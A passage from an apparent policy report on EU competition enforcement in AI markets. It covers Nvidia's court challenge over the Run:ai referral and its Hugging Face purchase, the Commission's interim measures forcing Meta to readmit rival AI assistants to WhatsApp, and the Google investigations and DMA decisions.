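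A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog raised a different possibility, that Nvidia might want to shelve Run:ai's product because it helps customers get more work out of the chips they have, which could reduce chip sales. This would be a killer acquisition aimed at a threat to demand instead of a direct competitor. It seems unlikely because customers could have bought similar software elsewhere, and Nvidia was selling chips about as fast as it could supply them.

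### Nvidia's court challenge

On 10 January 2025, three weeks after getting its clearance, Nvidia sued the Commission before the General Court, asking the judges to annul the 31 October decision to accept Italy's request. Nvidia is not challenging the clearance, and as Foo wrote for Reuters, the case does not affect the completed purchase. The result matters to Nvidia because the Commission could use the same procedure to review its later deals.

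*Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises Nvidia's two pleas. The first is that Article 22 does not allow a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". Nvidia argues that the Commission's reading conflicts with Illumina/Grail, the article's history and purpose, and general principles including legal certainty and equal treatment. The second plea is that Italy made its request too late. A state has 15 working days from the deal's notification or, if none is required, from the day the deal is made known to the state. Nvidia had announced the purchase in April, so the second plea may depend on whether the period began with the notification in Italy or earlier.

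The first plea matters far more, because the reasoning in Illumina/Grail can support either side. Italian law let the AGCM review the deal, as that judgment requires. But the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright observes that the Court of Justice did not consider discretionary call-in powers, and that such powers arguably do not resolve its concern about legal certainty.

The General Court heard the case on 11 and 12 March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026). Nvidia told the judges that the Commission was making another "unlawful attempt" to extend its powers without legislation (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). The company said the Commission was "fundamentally wrong" to claim that it could accept referrals based on "qualitative" powers, which depend on an authority's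 assessment rather than on a fixed figure.

The Commission therefore holds that a national call-in power is enough for a referral, whether or not the national law sets a numerical limit. Vestager took the same view on the day of the Illumina/Grail judgment. The best argument for it is that the uncertainty comes from Italian law. A company whose deal Italy can call in already has to plan for a review, and a referral only changes which authority conducts it. But in Illumina/Grail the Court refused to let Article 22 serve as a general correction for the thresholds. If enough states adopt broad call-in powers, their referrals would give the Commission much the same correction.

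In July 2025 the General Court upheld a different Article 22 referral, from Luxembourg, concerning a drinks wholesaler (Wilson Sonsini, *Summary of Key Developments*, 2025). The ruling offers little guidance on Nvidia's first plea because Luxembourg has no merger law of its own.

Reports list the judgment for 16 December 2026, but that date is unconfirmed. The possible results differ a good deal in their reach:

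- If Nvidia loses, states with call-in powers, which include Denmark, Ireland and Sweden as well as Italy, can go on referring small deals. Other states would have a reason to adopt such powers.
- If Nvidia wins on the first plea, the Commission loses referrals that rest on discretionary call-ins. The national authorities could still review the deals themselves, so a company might face several national reviews instead of one in Brussels. Weil sees pressure to amend the Merger Regulation as a possible consequence.
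- If Nvidia wins only on timing, the call-in route survives, but authorities would have to refer deals more quickly.

The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, so the question may stay open for another year or more.

### Hugging Face

The ruling has become more important since Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. Its website is the main place where developers publish and download open AI models and datasets, and its free software libraries help them run those models on different kinds of chip. Nvidia invested in the company in 2023 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report*, 2026), in a funding round that also included AMD and Intel. The purchase would be Nvidia's second-largest, according to Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub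 Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026), and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue. That implies revenue of about $150 million, or roughly €130 million, which is probably too little for the Commission to have jurisdiction:

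- Under the first set of thresholds, Hugging Face would need more than €250 million of turnover in the EU alone. Its worldwide revenue is only about half of that.
- Under the second set, it would need more than €100 million in the EU, or over three-quarters of its worldwide revenue. It would also need more than €25 million in each of at least three member states. This is arithmetically possible but very unlikely for a company with customers around the world.

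The Commission uses turnover from the last audited accounts, which is normally lower than current turnover if a company is growing. It would therefore almost certainly need a referral to review a deal worth about €11 billion.

Germany may be the most promising source of a referral. The price is many times Germany's fixed deal-value threshold, and Hugging Face probably has far more users there than Inflection's chatbot had. Austria has a similar threshold of €200 million. A referral from either country would give a company more certainty than an Italian call-in, so it might well survive even if Nvidia wins its court case. Nvidia could also ask the Commission to take over the review if the deal fell under the merger laws of at least three member states. No member state appears to have called in the deal or referred it so far. In the United States, the Justice Department is asking whether the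 purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will remain open across models, frameworks, clouds and computing platforms. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that hardware neutrality will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. Nvidia could harm rival chipmakers without blocking their chips. Hugging Face's engineers could support a new AMD chip a few months late, or optimise popular models for Nvidia first. Hugging Face's website could also display Nvidia's own models more prominently than others, and Nvidia might learn from usage data which competing chips were gaining customers.

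The European Commission would find it harder to apply the reasoning it used to clear Run:ai to Hugging Face. Run:ai was one of several similar products, while developers come to Hugging Face because so many others already publish there. Its openness limits what Nvidia could do, since developers can copy most of the models and libraries and host them elsewhere. But they would have to persuade much of the community to move with them.

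One argument for the deal is that Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep open models plentiful, since people need chips to run them. It can also pay to store and distribute very large files that most users download for free. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) raised the possibility that a well-funded platform for open models could help European companies run AI on their own machines instead of renting it from an American developer. They would probably still run it on American chips. However, Nvidia has much less reason to treat all chips equally than to welcome all models.

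Huang's promise is not legally binding. If the Commission gained jurisdiction over the deal and found a problem, it could accept a binding version, as it did with Broadcom's promise on VMware. Compliance would be difficult to monitor because outsiders can easily check whether an interface is open, but not whether engineers put the same effort into supporting each company's chips.

### Inquiries into Nvidia's conduct

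Merger reviews cover only what Nvidia buys, so the Commission would have to use Article 102 to act against its sales practices. The Commission's preliminary investigations into AI chips cover GPUs and the specialised chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. The European Union names tying and bundling among the risks in these markets. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case against Nvidia. If it did, it would have to establish dominance again for the market and period in question, even though it found in the Run:ai decision that Nvidia is probably dominant.

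France's competition authority is further along. It searched Nvidia's French premises in September 2023, and in a 2024 study of generative AI it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA. In July 2026 it said its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority can apply Article 102 itself, but it loses that power over a case if the Commission opens formal proceedings on the same conduct. The Commission therefore has a practical reason to let the French finish first.

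## Ribera's approach to AI and the Meta and Google cases

Teresa Ribera has brought the Commission's most forceful AI cases, against Meta and Google, under the rules on company conduct rather than merger law. Both companies can promote their own AI through their services, which hundreds of millions of Europeans already use.

### What Ribera has said

On 12 March 2026 Ribera told a competition conference in Berlin, "We are looking at the entire AI stack". She listed its layers as applications, the models that power them, training data, cloud infrastructure and energy supply. Later that month she travelled to San Francisco for her first meetings with the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, according to BingX's *EU's Antitrust Chief to Meet Pichai, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jassy*, a summary of a Reuters report. Google and Meta were both under investigation at the time, and OpenAI stood to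 gain from the case against Meta.

On 17 June Ribera said that economic, technological and informational power were increasingly "in the very same few hands" and that AI was speeding this up (MLex (2026)). She also questioned whether this was good for democracy. Competition law has no test for harm to democracy, and Ribera seems to accept that limit. In an extract from the Berlin speech published by the European Commission, she said that enforcement can complement political priorities but that parliaments decide what those priorities are.

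In many of her speeches, Ribera responds to pressure from Washington, where officials have called EU digital rules a trade barrier. She said that the DMA had nothing to do with trade, and that she wanted "sincere engagement" from technology companies instead of "permanent circumvention" (Hirst and Crofts, *Ribera defends EU DMA against bias, user experience criticism*, 2026). In Madrid on 14 September, she said the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries (RTP, *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA*, 2026).

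Three days later, in a speech on AI at Fordham University's competition conference in New York, she gave the clearest summary of her policy. She said that one of her key aims since taking office had been to stop large companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". She added that antitrust enforcement had sometimes come too late in digital markets, so the EU also needed the DMA, which sets rules in advance. Vestager had also worried about leveraging, but she spent much of her time on partnerships between large companies and AI developers. Ribera's main cases are about how a company treats outsiders who need its platform.

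### The revision of the merger guidelines

When Ursula von der Leyen nominated Ribera in September 2024, she asked Ribera to modernise the Commission's merger guidelines, which explain how officials judge whether a deal harms competition. The 2004 guidelines cover mergers between competitors, and the 2008 guidelines cover deals between companies that sell different products, such as Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. In May 2025, the Commission opened a public consultation on replacing both sets.

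The most important change for technology deals concerns entrenchment, which occurs when a purchase makes a dominant company harder to challenge. In the Run:ai review, officials asked whether Nvidia could and would shut out particular rivals. They could also consider entrenchment, even if no rival loses access to anything. The Commission used this reasoning in 2023 to block the travel site Booking from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli, but the existing guidelines barely cover it. New guidelines could make such cases easier to bring and would partly meet ARTICLE 19's concern about dominant firms that grow through small acquisitions.

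The revision could also make some deals easier. Von der Leyen asked for more weight on innovation, investment and resilience, and many European companies want to merge to compete with American and Chinese ones. A large buyer could use the same arguments, for example that a start-up needs the buyer's money and computing power to grow. The effect on AI deals will depend on how much evidence of such benefits officials demand.

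New guidelines would leave the turnover thresholds as they are, so Microsoft's deal with Inflection would have escaped under any version of them.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline, for instance, can use it to answer passengers' questions. Until January 2026, AI companies could use it too, so people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke as they would a friend.

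On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface from 15 January 2026. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. Businesses could still use AI for tasks such as customer support, so the ban applied to companies whose main product was the assistant. The complainants included the developer of Poke and the French start-up Agentik, according to GDN Online. Ribera later said that half of the complainants were American.

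The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December. It left out Italy, whose competition authority already had a case. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* reports that Italy and Brazil both obtained exemptions from the ban, and that a complainant in the EU case said their speed exposed the Commission's delays. The criticism has some merit, because the Commission had three months between the ban's announcement and its start, and rivals outside Italy still lost their access.

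On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, saying that it intended to impose interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later changed its policy to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp but charge them for their messages. It had already been charging them in Italy since 16 February, and it began charging them in the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) on 11 March. These dates come from Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

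The Commission did not accept the fee as a solution. On 15 April it sent supplementary objections and, in agreement with the Italian authority, extended its investigation to Italy (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). A hearing followed on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Meta then offered rivals a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, 2026) and stopped charging in the EEA on 13 May. Because the offer was temporary, Meta could have brought the fee back.

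### The interim measures of 9 June

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, which included free use. It was the Commission's second such order under the current rules, after the one against Broadcom in 2019. (The press release mistakenly gives the year as 2009.) The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

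*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) summarises the Commission's reasoning on the two conditions for ordering interim measures.

The first condition is an apparent breach of the law. The Commission found that Meta had probably dominated the EEA market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that this finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and network effects. The Commission also found that Meta had probably abused its dominance by closing infrastructure that it had built for outsiders and previously let them use.

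The history of open access makes the Commission's case much easier. A company that has always kept a facility to itself normally has to share it only if competitors cannot do without it. The Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in a February 2025 ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused access to an app for finding charging stations. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without access, provided that the owner had not developed the platform solely for its own use. Before the ban took effect, Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* argued that this ruling would probably prevent Meta from refusing rival assistants. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable, which the Commission may not have to prove if the Android Auto ruling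 applies.

The Commission also had to show that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Ribera said that the charge was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, noted that she gave no figures. Meta's practice of charging for each message helps explain the problem. If an assistant answered one question with three messages, its developer paid three times. A shop may make a sale after exchanging a few messages with a customer, but a free chatbot can produce dozens of replies without earning anything. EU competition law treats an unreasonable price as a form of refusal, so the Commission's argument is legally sound if the numbers support it.

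The argument does not show that every fee would be unlawful. *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reports that Poke said it was open to "reasonable" charges and would prefer to pay per user. The Commission may have chosen free access partly because restoring the old terms meant it did not have to set a price.

The second condition is urgency, meaning a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission argued that newcomers could still challenge large companies in the market for AI assistants. If Meta kept them off WhatsApp for several years, they would lose users and their data, and a later victory in the case might not bring those back. Ribera said the market could have "tipped", as other markets had before regulators acted.

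This part of the decision is more debatable because it depends on a forecast. People can reach ChatGPT through its own app or website, and OpenAI had become one of the largest AI companies without relying on WhatsApp. Meta argued that access to WhatsApp was unnecessary, that technical pressures justified the exclusion, and that the fees had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a summary of the full decision published on 20 October. The first argument has some force for OpenAI but much less for a start-up such as Poke, which people use mainly by text message. The Commission's case for urgency is strongest for such companies.

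The Commission did not use the DMA, although Meta is a gatekeeper and the DMA has its own interim measures. Steptoe explains that none of the DMA's obligations covered the case. For example, the act requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants to its business interface.

### Meta's reply, compliance and appeal

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free.

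Meta's complaint was weaker in June than it sounded, because Meta was not then charging ordinary businesses for service messages, the replies they send after a customer writes to them. Those were the messages for which it had charged AI companies. Ordinary businesses did pay for some other kinds of message, such as advertising. Since 1 October 2026, Meta has charged all other businesses for service messages. Its argument is now stronger, because rival assistants in the EEA get for free something that a local shop has to pay for. However, a company could weaken any order for free access by introducing a general charge, which may be why the Commission tied the terms to a fixed date.

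Meta appears to have complied. Poke announced its return two days after the order, and OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to WhatsApp on 13 July, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports. ChatGPT returned only in the EEA, and Meta's terms still allow rival assistants only where the law requires it. Meta charges them in Brazil but has admitted them free of charge in Türkiye since 15 October. If Meta breaks the EU order, it could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, as well as daily penalties.

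Meta also appealed the order to the General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, so Meta would have to request a suspension separately.

Meta can point to a favourable precedent from 2001, when the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, and the court suspended them within a few months. As Steptoe recounts, the judges found that the legal case was open to serious doubt and that the harm was not irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew the measures. But the Commission had ordered IMS Health to license its copyright to competitors, whereas it told Meta only to restore its own earlier terms. Ribera stressed this difference, saying that the Meta order required no new engineering. The order's three-year duration may trouble the judges more, because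 that is a long time for a measure based on a preliminary view of the law.

Ribera has said she will use interim measures again in similar circumstances. The outcome of the appeal will largely determine how easily she can do so.

### Google's use of publishers' and creators' content

On 9 December 2025, five days after opening the Meta case, the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into how Google uses other people's content for AI. The investigation concerns two services.

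The first is Google Search, which puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results and also offers AI Mode, which answers questions much as a chatbot does. Both draw on websites. A reader who gets the answer from a summary may never visit the site that supplied it, and the publisher loses advertising income. The Commission is asking whether Google uses this material without paying properly for it, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in the search results. When the investigation began, a publisher could stop Google from training its Gemini models on an article, but that setting did not cover AI Overviews. Keeping text out of the summaries also meant limiting the preview shown in ordinary results.

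The second service is YouTube. People who upload videos must let Google use them for various purposes, including training AI, and Google does not pay the uploaders for that use. YouTube's terms also forbid other AI developers from training on the videos.

The Commission is therefore looking at two kinds of abuse. Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers and creators, and it may be giving itself an advantage over rival developers. The concern about rivals follows directly from the 2024 policy brief, which warned about privileged access to data. Unfair-terms cases are less common in EU practice, and the Commission would have to show what fair terms look like without an established market price for text used in AI summaries.

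If Google had to let rivals train on YouTube videos, competition between developers might improve, but more companies would be using creators' work without payment. A remedy that helped both rival developers and creators would probably have to let creators decide who may use their videos and on what terms.

Google said that the complaint behind the investigation risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever. Publishers benefit from Google's traffic, and some of them might lose readers if the summaries disappeared and people turned to chatbots instead. This gives publishers a reason to accept Google's terms voluntarily, but it does not explain why refusal should affect their ordinary search listings. In Britain, the CMA proposed in January 2026 that Google should have to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews, and Google said it was exploring such a control, which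 suggests that separating AI Overviews from ordinary search listings is technically possible.

Before the case began, Ribera publicly cited the concerns of publishers and creators about AI summaries and spoke of "the big theft of our data and intellectual creativity", as reported in CADE Project's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves*. She also raised possible breaches of copyright in a speech on the day the investigation opened, according to CRA, the consultancy that hosted the speech. Such remarks could help Google argue that she had prejudged the matter. They also blur the legal question, because a use of content can infringe copyright without being an abuse of dominance, and vice versa. The Commission has called the investigation a priority, but there is no legal deadline for completing it.

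### The DMA decisions on Android and search data

The DMA offers a faster route when one of its obligations covers the conduct. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Google must meet obligations it already had, and it adopted its decisions in July, in line with the six-month timetable. In this procedure the Commission tells the gatekeeper what compliance requires, without finding that it has broken the law. A gatekeeper that then fails to comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

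The first decision concerns Android, Google's operating system for phones. Under the DMA, Google must give other companies free and effective access to the same phone features that its own services use. An AI assistant is far more useful if a person can wake it by voice, let it see the screen and have it carry out tasks in other apps. If only Gemini can do these things, a rival's assistant may be less useful even if its model is better. The decision is meant to open these functions to rival assistants.

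The second decision concerns the data on rankings, queries, clicks and views that Google must share with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising personal data. These records show which results people found useful, and small search engines can collect far fewer of them. The data is also valuable for chatbots that search the web, so the proceedings also dealt with whether chatbot providers could qualify for it, even though the DMA grants the right to providers of search engines.

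Google objected to both proceedings from the start. It said that Android was open by design and that it already licensed search data to competitors. It argued that the additional rules did more to address competitors' grievances than to serve consumers, and that they would put privacy, security and innovation at risk.

The privacy objection is strongest for search data. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search records with the names removed, and reporters identified one user from her searches. Removing rare queries reduces this risk, but those are the queries a small search engine most needs help with. Google has a commercial interest in removing too many and its competitors in removing too few, which is a good reason for a public authority to set the method.

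Security matters more for Android. An assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps could do a lot of damage if it were malicious or badly made. The DMA allows Google to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system. Google could therefore demand security checks from rivals, but it would struggle to justify a restriction that its own assistant did not face.

The Commission first used this procedure in March 2025 to make Apple open iPhone features to other companies' devices. Apple challenged the decision in court, and Google has the same right to do so.
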